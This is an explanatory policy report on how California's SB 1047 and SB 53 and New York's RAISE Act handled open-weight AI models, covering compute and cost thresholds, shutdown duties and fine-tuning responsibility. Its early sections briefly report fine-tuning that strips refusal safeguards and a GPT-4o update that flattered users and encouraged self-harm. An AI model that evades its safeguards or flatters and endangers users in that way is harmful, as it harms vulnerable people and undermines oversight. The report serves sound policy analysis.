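# Open-source objections and accommodations in California and New York frontier AI bills

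## Open-weight models and the three bills

Between February 2024 and March 2026, legislators in California and New York wrote three bills on the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. Its successor, SB 53, is in force, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three put duties on the companies that train such models. Legislators first wrote some of those duties on the assumption that a company still controls its model after release. A company keeps that control if it runs the model on its own servers, but mostly loses it if it publishes the model for anyone to download. People who publish and use these open-weight models objected, and legislators then rewrote or dropped many of those provisions.

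### What a developer releases

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long chain of calculations. The model's weights are the numbers that control those calculations. In training, the developer runs a vast number of examples through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. According to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the weights encode what the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and software to run them has a working model.

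All three bills use the amount of computation in training to define which models they cover, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, or arithmetic operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the staff analysis for the bill's hearing of 18 June 2024, includes bill text covering computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations.

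Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new data, which changes its weights. It costs very little compared with the original training. The committee's staff used a leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text) for GPT-4's initial training, though they warned that the figure might not be reliable. OpenAI told customers that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, which the staff estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens. By those figures, a noticeable change takes about one 65-millionth as much data as the original training, though a noticeable change is far from a dangerous one.

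Developers differ in how much access to their models they give outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) ranks models by level of access, starting with those that nobody outside the company can use. At higher levels, users reach the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. Anthropic's Claude 4, for example, runs on servers under the company's control, and users receive only its answers. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-5, but again through its own interface. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters, or weights, modify them, and run the model on a private or rented machine.

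People often call open-weight models open source, but most don't meet the strict definition. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires that anyone be allowed to use, study, modify and share an open-source AI system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the training code and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Releasing only the weights doesn't meet these requirements. The Llama models don't meet them either, because they have a restrictive license and come without training code. The Decoder reported that Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla, thinks the definition demands far more transparency than most AI companies offer. The June 2024 text of SB 1047 defined an "open-source artificial intelligence model" more loosely, as one that people could freely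 obtain, modify and redistribute, and didn't mention data or code. In the arguments over the three bills, "open source" nearly always means open-weight.

### What the developer gives up

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has released them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A hosting site can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can still find a copy elsewhere. Some developers don't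 rely on a host. NTIA notes that the French company Mistral published its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

The developer of an open-weight model also loses the ability to oversee its use. A company that serves its model through an API can ask customers who they are, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this for downloaded copies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, accept that developers of open-weight models cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so the admission counts for more than it would from a critic. They add that API providers, too, have only a narrow view of what their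 customers do downstream. The difference is still large enough to matter for a statute, because a duty to report harmful incidents achieves little if the developer learns of them only from news reports.

People who run open-weight models can also modify them to remove safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but further training can undo the refusals. Separate filters that screen inputs and outputs are even easier to remove, since the person running the model can leave them off. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken the refusals by accident.

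It is less clear how much danger this creates. Closed models are also vulnerable, since users find wordings that get around refusals, and some companies sell fine-tuning access that people can abuse. The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which for now confines the worst misuse to well-resourced actors. Developers can also partly protect open-weight models by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this can resist hostile fine-tuning ten times as well as protections added afterward. OpenAI used some techniques of this kind on its gpt-oss models and reported that even its own hostile fine-tuning did not push them past its high-capability threshold. But Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any safeguard, and that developers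 can at best make this laborious.

These worries grow as open-weight models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best of them less than a year behind the best closed models. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model on one set of questions about biological risk.

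### What everyone else gains

Business users most readily cite competition as a benefit of open weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A startup or university that downloads one avoids that expense and can start adapting it right away, for instance to legal drafting, medical notes, or a minority language that a large company has no commercial reason to serve. NTIA concluded that open weights take control of the market away from a few large developers and bring in people with fewer resources.

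Outside scrutiny is a safety benefit, and defenders of open release resent that safety debates leave it out. Independent researchers who have the weights can check a developer's claims against the model's behavior. Testers simulating attacks can use the same tools as real attackers, whereas an API would only let them send requests and read the replies. Having more people examine a model makes finding a serious flaw more likely but not certain, and a fix reaches only users who choose to install it.

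Some research can't be done without a model's weights. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, often requires them, as does some work on making models behave as intended. Casper and colleagues, who take the risks seriously, credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. But if the training data and code aren't released with the weights, nobody else can repeat the training from start to finish.

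Privacy is the simplest of the benefits. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines and never send a patient's or client's records to an AI company. Users have this privacy because the developer can't see what they do with their copies. A rule that required developers to monitor every copy would destroy the confidentiality that makes local copies worth having, and I see no way to draft a rule that fully preserves both monitoring and confidentiality.

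Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on what a release is compared with. Many researchers ask about marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models and other technologies already allow. In July 2024, with SB 1047 halfway through the legislature, NTIA applied that test and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out for the future. It advised the federal government to monitor the risks and prepare to act. The weakness of the test is that a series of releases, each acceptable compared with the last, can add up to a large total risk. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who supported SB 1047, put more stress on permanence. He argues in *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) that open models carry a risk of irreversible harm that no clause in the terms of service can remedy.

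### The bills in order

None of the three bills banned open release itself. The problems came from duties that applied to every developer, and the wording of those duties kept changing. LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists twelve texts of SB 1047: the original, ten amended versions and the final one. An objection from May 2024 may therefore concern wording that was gone by August.

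A committee amendment is a change that a legislative committee adopts while a bill is before it, often as a condition of letting the bill proceed. An enrolled bill is the final text that both houses have passed and sent to the governor to sign or veto. In New York, a chapter amendment is a follow-up law that changes a newly signed bill in ways the governor and legislators agreed on when the governor signed it.

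- **7 February 2024:** Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California.
- **3 September 2024:** The enrolled text of SB 1047 appears, and it reaches the governor six days later.
- **29 September 2024:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **5 March 2025:** Assemblymember Alex Bores introduces the RAISE Act in New York, a date that AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) records. SB 1047 was his inspiration, according to MultiState's *The RAISE Act*. Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsors the Senate version.
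- **12 June 2025:** The New York Senate passes the RAISE Act, after the Assembly.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, which relies on disclosure. It takes effect on 1 January 2026.
- **19 December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act, as the sponsors announce in New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), on condition that legislators amend it.
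- **27 March 2026:** Hochul signs the chapter amendment, which brings the RAISE Act close to SB 53, as the law firm Cooley explains in Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).
- **1 January 2027:** The amended RAISE Act takes effect.

### The parties

In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside group that promotes it, and the legislator who carries it is its author. In New York, the sponsors are the legislators who carry the bill.

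- **Scott Wiener**, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and has spoken in favor of open models.
- **The Center for AI Safety Action Fund**, the advocacy arm of a research nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, co-sponsored SB 1047.
- **Encode**, a youth-led advocacy group then called Encode Justice, was another co-sponsor.
- **Meta** publishes the Llama models and opposed SB 1047.
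- **The AI Alliance** is a coalition of companies and research institutions, founded by IBM and Meta, that promotes open AI development.
- **Mozilla** makes the Firefox browser and has long campaigned for open-source software.
- **Hugging Face** runs the main website from which people download open-weight models.
- **EleutherAI** is a nonprofit research group that trains and publishes its own open models.
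- **Alex Bores**, a Democratic member of the New York Assembly, introduced the RAISE Act.
- **Andrew Gounardes**, a Democratic state senator from Brooklyn, carried it in the New York Senate.

Google and OpenAI, whose leading models are closed, opposed SB 1047, as did open-weight developers. OpenAI argued that national security risks were a federal matter. Anthropic, also a closed developer, gave the bill measured support after legislators adopted some of its suggestions. The June 2024 committee analysis lists the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, under "support if amended."

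## SB 1047's compute and cost thresholds

Most of SB 1047's duties applied only to developers of covered models. Early versions of the bill covered any model expected to perform well enough, however little it cost to train. The final version covered a newly trained model only if its training used a very large amount of computation and cost more than $100 million.

### From performance to cost

The original bill of 7 February 2024, reprinted in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP "in 2024", if it was expected to perform similarly on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing leading models), or if it fell short on a particular benchmark but was "of otherwise similar general capability." The law firm Foley (2024) points out that the 10^26 figure mirrors President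 Biden's executive order on AI.

The words "in 2024" seemed to limit the compute test to models trained that year. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, the drafters had meant to remove them. The 16 April text, listed on LegiScan, moved the words to the performance test. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and any model whose training compute was large enough to suggest "similar or greater performance" to a 2024 model above that threshold, but no longer included the third case. The Senate passed the bill with this definition in May, by 32 votes to 1.

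The 5 June version, also on LegiScan, dropped the performance test and added a cost condition. A covered model now had to exceed 10^26 FLOP, and that computation had to cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing, as reasonably assessed by the developer. From 2026, the dollar figure would rise each year with California's consumer price index. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* had already described covered models as costing over $100 million, which was inaccurate until the June amendment because the earlier text also covered models of similar capability at any price.

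Further amendments that month based the cost threshold on prices at the start of training. Developers needed to know the price by then because some of their duties began before training. The same amendments let a state body revise the FLOP figure from 2027. The enrolled bill, which appears in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), kept both changes and gave the power to revise the figure to California's Government Operations Agency. It also set separate, lower thresholds for people who fine-tune a covered model.

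### Why the performance test alarmed open-model developers

Better data and model designs keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. The spring text fixed the standard at 2024 performance, so the computation needed to meet it would have fallen every year. *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, a July 2024 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, concluded that the bill would therefore have covered more models over time.

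As a rough example, suppose that a model at the 2024 standard costs $140 million to train, and that the computation needed and the price of computation both halve each year, the first because of better methods. The same performance would then cost $35 million in 2025, about $9 million in 2026 and about $550,000 in 2028. These rates are assumptions, and slower progress would stretch the timetable. But eventually a university laboratory or a small open-source group could have trained a covered model, long after the leading companies had moved on to much stronger ones.

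Developers would also have struggled to apply the test. In June 2024, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of 10^26 FLOP. Before training, a developer would therefore have had to compare its planned model with one that, as far as the staff knew, nobody had yet trained. The bill also didn't name the benchmarks to use for the comparison.

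Supporters answered that weaker models could qualify for an exemption. Under the spring text, a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. It could do this by comparing its model with one that was already exempt, or with an uncovered model that clearly posed no such danger, and showing that its own would score lower on every relevant benchmark and be no more capable overall. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a newsletter post supporting the original design, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a developer whose model was less capable than the best models already considered safe only had to point this out.

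The exemption would have spared many small developers the heaviest duties, but they would still have had to certify their reasons for claiming it, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office. A developer that claimed it by honest mistake could have stayed within the law by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and ceasing to operate the model. However, a developer that had already published the model's weights could have shut down only the copies it ran itself.

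The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers couldn't test a model before training it and couldn't train it before claiming the exemption. The second claim was wrong, because a developer could train the model under the bill's safeguards, test it afterward and then claim the exemption. The Assembly committee removed the exemption anyway, reasoning that if models above a certain size are inherently risky, it makes little sense to excuse some of them entirely. If the performance test had still been in the bill, the small developers it covered would no longer have been able to claim an exemption.

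### What 10^26 FLOP costs

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × the number of parameters (weights) × the number of training tokens. The six operations per parameter per token are roughly one multiplication and one addition to produce the model's output, plus about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Understanding AI reports Meta's figure for the model's training compute as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half the 10^26 FLOP threshold. By the formula, that implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens. A model with the same number of parameters would cross the threshold at about 41 trillion tokens.

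Converting operations into dollars takes two more figures, the speed of the chips and their rental price. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip in 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the numerical precision common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed:

- One H100 performs 0.4 × 10^15 × 3,600, or about 1.4 × 10^18, operations in an hour.
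- At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours.
- At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the run costs about $140 million.
- At about $1.43 an hour, it costs exactly $100 million.

Estimates from 2024 were lower. In July, Understanding AI put the cost of 10^26 FLOP at roughly $100 million, the bill's cost threshold, which implies $1.43 per H100-hour at 40% utilization. Mowshowitz relayed a rough calculation by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of $70 million, or $110 million on the older A100 chip. The $70 million figure implies $1 per H100-hour at 40% utilization, but it also fits $2.50 per hour at full utilization, so Clark may have assumed higher utilization rather than a lower rental price.

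The bill counted operations, but cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, so developers near the threshold had to decide for themselves what utilization to assume. The break-even price is about $1.08 an hour at 30% utilization and $1.80 at 50%. Two developers planning runs of the same size could reasonably have reached opposite conclusions about whether the bill covered them.

The next table keeps utilization at 40% and varies the price.

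| Price per H100-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Computation that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $210 million | 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $2.00 | $140 million | 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $1.43 | $100 million | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| $1.00 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP |

At compute prices above $1.43 an hour, the bill covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Below that price, it covers only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so each further fall in price lets developers train larger models without being covered. A new chip that does more work per dollar has the same effect, and Clark expected Nvidia's B100 to cut costs much further.

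### What the agency could change

The Senate's version told the Frontier Model Division only to issue guidance on "technical thresholds and benchmarks" for identifying covered models, according to the replaced wording shown in the 5 June text on LegiScan. Such guidance might have influenced how developers applied the performance test, but it could not have replaced the figure of 10^26. Understanding AI therefore overstated the provision when it reported that the Senate's version already let officials change the compute threshold.

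The Assembly committee added the power to change the 10^26 FLOP threshold, and its staff saw reasons to lower or raise it. Better data and designs might one day make a model trained on 10^25 FLOP capable of critical harm, and the European Union had already set a comparable threshold at that level. On the other hand, models trained on 10^26 FLOP might turn out to be harmless, and in five years it might make no sense to test them rigorously when far larger ones existed.

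The committee's version required any new threshold to reflect the scientific literature and accepted standards, and to apply to the models that posed "the greatest risk" of enabling critical harms. The enrolled text loosened this to models that pose "significant risk". It required the agency to update the thresholds every year after considering the views of groups including the open-source community. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for that community, had to approve each change.

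The agency could not change the $100 million threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, was very confident that 10^26 FLOP would cost less than that by 2027, and concluded that the agency could then raise the compute threshold but not effectively lower it. The table supports him if the price falls that far. At $1 an hour, lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would cover no additional models, because any model that cost more than $100 million would already exceed 10^26. Raising it to 10^27 would exempt every model between about 1.4 × 10^26 and 10^27.

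If the price stayed at $2, the agency could have extended the bill slightly, to cover models trained with as little as 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, at about $53 million, and the 10^25 FLOP model that worried the committee's staff, at about $14 million, would still have been well outside it. The staff accepted that if cheap models proved dangerous, the legislature might have to change the dollar figure. A later legislature could also have changed it for worse reasons, but only by passing another law.

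### Startups, universities and the cost of the change

Mowshowitz was also answering the claim that SB 1047 would burden academics and small businesses. That claim was a fair prediction about later years under the spring text, though the exemption would have lightened the burden, but it was wrong about developers training their own models under the June text. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, describes the cost condition as designed to exclude small companies' models. A well-funded startup might spend $100 million on computation for one model, but few people would call such a company small.

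Startups and universities had a better argument about the open-weight models they download. If the bill had discouraged Meta from publishing its next large model, they would have lost access to it, and no cost threshold exempting their own training would have prevented that.

Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, objected that the June change would make the law weaker over time, whereas the earlier version would have grown stronger. Understanding AI, though critical of the bill, raised the same problem, arguing that a model's dangers depend on its capabilities rather than its developer's spending. AI companies were already releasing mid-sized models that beat the largest models of the previous generation. If that continued, they might never need to spend $100 million on one model, and the bill would cover nobody. Many supporters accepted this risk because they expected the cost of leading models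 to keep rising.

A cost threshold covers the first company to reach a dangerous capability at great expense but can miss companies that reach it later for less. Since open-weight models follow closely behind closed ones, some of the later models would probably have been open-weight. The performance test would have covered them, along with many harmless models. Under the final text, the first company would have had to assess its model for critical harms before release, while a cheaper open-weight model with the same capability could have been released without one.

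## SB 1047's full-shutdown requirement

Before training a model that would cross SB 1047's thresholds, a developer had to have the ability to shut it down. Developers that publish a model's weights can turn off only the copies on their own servers, so what the requirement meant for them depended on which copies a "full shutdown" had to include.

The bill required only that developers be able to carry out a full shutdown and let them decide when to do so. Each developer had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would manage its model's risks and describing the conditions under which it would order a shutdown. The enrolled text, which AGORA reproduces, also required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid that relied on the model.

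Legislators rewrote the definition of a full shutdown at least three times after the Senate passed the bill. The table paraphrases each stage.

| Text | What a full shutdown had to stop |
|---|---|
| Original, until 5 June 2024 | A covered model, with all copies and derivatives, on every computer and storage device in the "custody, control, or possession of a person" |
| 5 June | The same, but only on machines held by the developer or by the operator of a computing cluster, and not where access came through a standard license open to all |
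| Committee text, 18 June | Any of: the training of a covered model; a covered model; all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer |
| Enrolled | All three items in the committee text, but a covered model now counted only if a developer controlled it |

### The original wording and the objection

The words "a person" made the original definition a problem, because the bill defined a person as any individual, company or nongovernmental organization. Read literally, the bill required a developer to be able to shut down the model even on a stranger's laptop in another country, and to have this ability before training began.

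Mowshowitz believed that the drafters meant the requirement to cover only the developer's own copies. The requirement makes more sense on that reading, but the wording doesn't support it well. The neighboring provision on cybersecurity refers to weights escaping from "the developer's custody," so the drafters could specify the developer when they meant to. A lawyer advising an open-weight company in April 2024 could not have promised that a court would read "a person" so narrowly.

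In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance objected that developers lose control of a model by design once someone else downloads it. It asked legislators to determine how a shutdown could work for open models before requiring one, and to limit developers' duties to situations where developers have control.

The spring text excused a model from the shutdown requirement if it qualified for the limited duty exemption. The Alliance expected few if any open-weight models to qualify. A model counted as hazardous even if the dangerous ability appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it, and the Alliance argued that fine-tuning can add almost any ability to a model.

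The California Chamber of Commerce made the same objection in terms of liability. In a letter that CalChamber (2024) summarized in April, it complained that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be held liable for uses they could not control. It wanted the user who intended the harm to be liable.

The Chamber was right that building a switch into the model would not work as a way to comply. Weights are only numbers, so any remote shutdown code would have to be in the software that runs them, and a user could avoid it by loading the same weights into other software. Under a literal reading of the original wording, an open-weight developer could have complied reliably only by not publishing the weights.

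Wiener replied that he had never meant the requirement to cover copies outside a developer's control. The amendments he then accepted fit that explanation better than his original wording did.

### The license exception

On 5 June, legislators replaced "a person" with two kinds of holder, the developer of the original model and anyone operating a computing cluster. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) shows both wordings. The shutdown requirement no longer covered a copy on a stranger's laptop, but it still covered copies on large clouds. Because the duty fell on the developer, it would have needed some way to stop its model on another company's machines.

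A new exception dealt with most of those copies. It excluded a model if people had access to it under a license that the developer neither granted "on a discretionary basis" nor negotiated separately with them. Open-weight licenses usually qualify, because the developer offers everyone the same terms and doesn't choose who may accept them. The exception would not have covered a license that a bank negotiated for a closed model's weights. If the bank ran the model on a rented cluster, the developer would still have needed a way to shut the model down there.

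According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, the exception was meant to address a concern that only closed models could meet the shutdown requirement. The Chamber told the Assembly committee that the exclusions still did too little and were "unnecessarily difficult to interpret as drafted."

The complaint about readability was fair, because the exception never mentioned open models and readers had to infer from two negatives that it covered them. It also excluded a *model* accessed through an open license, rather than a *copy*, so a developer could have argued that publishing the weights took the whole model out of the definition, including the copy on its own servers. A license that was open to most people but required the largest companies to ask permission would have been even harder to classify.

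Mowshowitz, by contrast, thought the 5 June text so clear that he called any remaining worry about open weights "Obvious Nonsense." He was right on the main point, because the bill no longer gave any good basis for requiring a developer to shut down a copy that someone had downloaded under an ordinary open license. But it took some legal skill to see this, which many of the people who were worried didn't have.

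### The committee's rewrite

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced both the list of machines and the license exception with a control test, under which covered model derivatives counted only if a developer controlled them. Because the bill defined derivatives to include unmodified copies, the change excluded ordinary downloaded copies as well as modified ones.

Committee staff explained that a developer could now build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model, rather than into the model. The developer would stop the program or cut power to the machines, which works only on machines the developer controls. The staff assured the open-source community that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch."

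At the hearing on 18 June, Wiener accepted the committee's amendments, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. The committee approved the bill 8 to 0.

The committee's definition still left one gap, because it limited derivatives to those a developer controlled but listed "a covered model" with no such limit. This may have been harmless, because if every copy is a derivative, "a covered model" can only mean the developer's original. But a downloaded file contains the same numbers as the original, so it too meets the compute and cost thresholds. A determined opponent could have used those three words to argue that the shutdown requirement still covered downloaded copies.

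The committee's list also began with "any of the following," so a developer might have claimed to comply if it could stop just one item on the list, such as training.

The enrolled text fixed both problems by limiting "a covered model" to one controlled by a developer and changing "any" to "all." The California Legislature added the limit after 18 June and no later than 22 August, because its 22 August text includes it. According to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the legislature amended the bill on 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. The 20 June amendments followed directly from the committee's vote, so the limit was more likely added in July or August.

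Legislators had now given the AI Alliance the limit it asked for, at least on shutdown. They had also made the requirement stricter for the copies it still covered, because a developer had to be able to stop all of them.

### Three copies of one model

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a covered model under a standard open license and sells access to a copy on its own servers. A startup downloads the weights and runs them on machines in its office. A drug company also downloads them and runs them on rented cloud servers.

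The enrolled text requires the developer to be able to stop the copy on its own servers and halt any further training of a covered model. This duty doesn't cover the other two copies, because the developer doesn't control them.

Nobody has a legal duty to be able to shut down the startup's copy of the model. The startup can switch off its own machines, but the bill doesn't require it to plan for this or to say when it would do so. The startup would take on these duties only if it fine-tuned the model so heavily that it became a developer itself.

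The drug company's copy depends on a separate duty in section 22604, which required operators of computing clusters to be able to shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control." Operators also had to identify the customer, ask about its business purpose, assess whether it meant to train a covered model, and keep records for seven years. An operator that failed to do this could be fined up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one, and $10 million in total for related violations.

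Two conditions greatly narrowed this duty. The cluster had to reach the bill's minimum capacity, equal to about 100,000 H100 chips, and a customer had to be using enough computing resources to train a covered model. Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes roughly 70 million H100-hours, or nearly five months on 20,000 chips.

Running a model takes far less computing power than training one. At two bytes per weight, the weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A customer renting 16 chips would need about 500 years to use 70 million chip-hours. The bill set no period over which to count a customer's use, but on any sensible reading the drug company would be far below the level that triggers the cloud provider's duty, unless it was also renting thousands of chips for something else.

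The requirements for the same three copies were different under the earlier texts. Read literally, the original required the developer to be able to stop all of them. The natural reading of the 5 June text is that the developer had to be able to stop only its own, because the license exception excluded the copy in the cloud.

That exception may also have weakened the cloud provider's duty. As of 5 June, section 22604 required cluster operators to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" in an emergency, but the definition of that term excluded models under open licenses. Read literally, the section didn't require a cloud provider to be able to stop an open-weight model, even on its largest customer's machines. The committee's rewrite removed the exception and applied the duty to the customer's computing resources, whatever model they were running. This gave cloud providers a clearer duty over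 what their biggest customers did, even as legislators limited the developer's duty to what it controlled.

The enrolled wording was still clumsy. Section 22604 applied the term "full shutdown" to models under a customer's control, although the bill's definition covered only models under a developer's control. A court would probably have read the section as requiring the provider to be able to turn off the customer's machines, because the narrower reading would have left the section with little effect.

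### What remained of the requirement

The requirement had its full effect on an open-weight developer before release, when the developer held every copy and could stop a model that behaved dangerously during training or internal tests. After publishing the weights, the developer had to be able to shut down only the copies it still held, a shrinking share of those in use.

The control limit also helped closed developers. A company whose weights are stolen doesn't control the thief's copy, so the enrolled text did not require it to be able to shut that copy down. The original definition referred to machines in the possession of "a person," which would have included the thief's. The enrolled bill addressed theft by requiring developers to protect against it and to report it to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it.

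Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who opposed the bill, argued that the shutdown requirement would frighten people who build on open models. A company will hesitate to spend a year adapting a downloaded model if it thinks someone else might switch the model off. This was a serious argument against the original definition, and the committee's unqualified phrase "a covered model" later gave it some support. But it doesn't fit the enrolled text, under which a company that had downloaded the weights could keep running them even if the developer shut down every machine it owned. The bill's court remedies also gave little cause for fear. The July text let a court order the shutdown or deletion of a model in special cases, but Orrick (2024) describes that power as covering models controlled by developers, and the August amendments removed it from the remedies.

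Companies that used the model through the developer's own servers were more exposed, because they would lose access without warning if the developer shut it down. If the model was open-weight, they could download the weights and run the model elsewhere. Customers of a closed model could not, so if fear of a shutdown influenced companies' choices at all, it should have pushed some of them toward open models.

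Li may still have been right about how people felt about the bill. Some who had heard in the spring that California wanted a kill switch in every large model had probably not read the amended definition in August. But the legislature had already removed the wording they objected to, so it could do little more to address their objection.

Mowshowitz thought the exception was too lenient. The shutdown requirement was meant to ensure that someone could stop a dangerous model, which nobody can do once the weights are public. In his view, lawmakers had excused open-weight developers from a safety rule because releasing the weights made it impossible to obey. He made the same complaint about incident reports, since the 5 June text also stopped requiring developers to report on copies they didn't control.

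He was right about the danger, and no supporter of open weights has a technical answer to it. But developers cannot stop every copy of an open-weight model, so requiring them to be able to do so would have made it unlawful to publish any covered model's weights, even if tests had shown the model to be harmless. To prevent the release of dangerous open-weight models, legislators needed a rule that distinguished them from safe ones. SB 1047 had such a rule in its release prohibition, which applied to both open-weight and closed models and barred publication where the risk of critical harm was unreasonable.

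The bill therefore relied on the developer's judgment at the moment of release. If the developer missed a danger, section 22604 would have provided a partial safeguard. If someone rented a huge cluster to retrain a released model for a harmful purpose, the provider would have known the customer's identity and been able to stop the work. But the section would not have covered someone who ran the model on 16 chips to plan an attack, because the customer would have been too small.

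## SB 1047 and responsibility for modified copies of a model

Under SB 1047, a model's original developer kept some duties for copies that other people fine-tuned, unless the fine-tuning was heavy enough to make the copy a new model with a new developer. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights therefore had to consider what others might turn it into. Legislators first set the threshold for a new model on 5 June 2024 and changed it twice by the end of August.

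### From 25% to $10 million

The spring text of SB 1047 treated any modified copy of a model as a "derivative model" and excluded only models trained entirely independently. A company could have downloaded a model and spent more on retraining it than the original developer had spent on creating it, and the result would still have been a derivative. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on LessWrong, criticized the bill for offering no reasonable way to tell a derivative from a new model. Mowshowitz considered this the bill's biggest flaw at the time, because developers who published weights might have become liable for unrelated models that others built on top of theirs.

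Under the 5 June text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a copy stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold was 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Mowshowitz had suggested much the same fix, and argued that below 25% the original developer had done most of the work and should bear the consequences.

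Many companies keep their training compute secret, and a fine-tuner who doesn't know that figure can't calculate 25% of it. The 5 June text therefore required a developer that let others fine-tune its model to give each fine-tuner enough information to tell whether they had crossed the 25% threshold.

The bill was less clear about who became responsible above 25%. A fine-tuned model was a covered model only if its training exceeded 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, and the bill didn't specify whether the original training counted toward those totals. If the original training didn't count, a company could have spent $50 million on fine-tuning, released the original developer from responsibility and taken on none itself.

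In its June rewrite, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced the 25% threshold with a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Any model fine-tuned with that much computation became a covered model in its own right, with the fine-tuner as its developer. Fine-tuners now had to measure only their own computation. The fixed figure also helped developers of the largest models. If a model took 10^27 FLOP to train, the 25% rule would have kept its developer responsible until someone spent about $350 million on fine-tuning, at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization. Under the committee's rule, responsibility would have passed to the fine-tuner at about $42 million.

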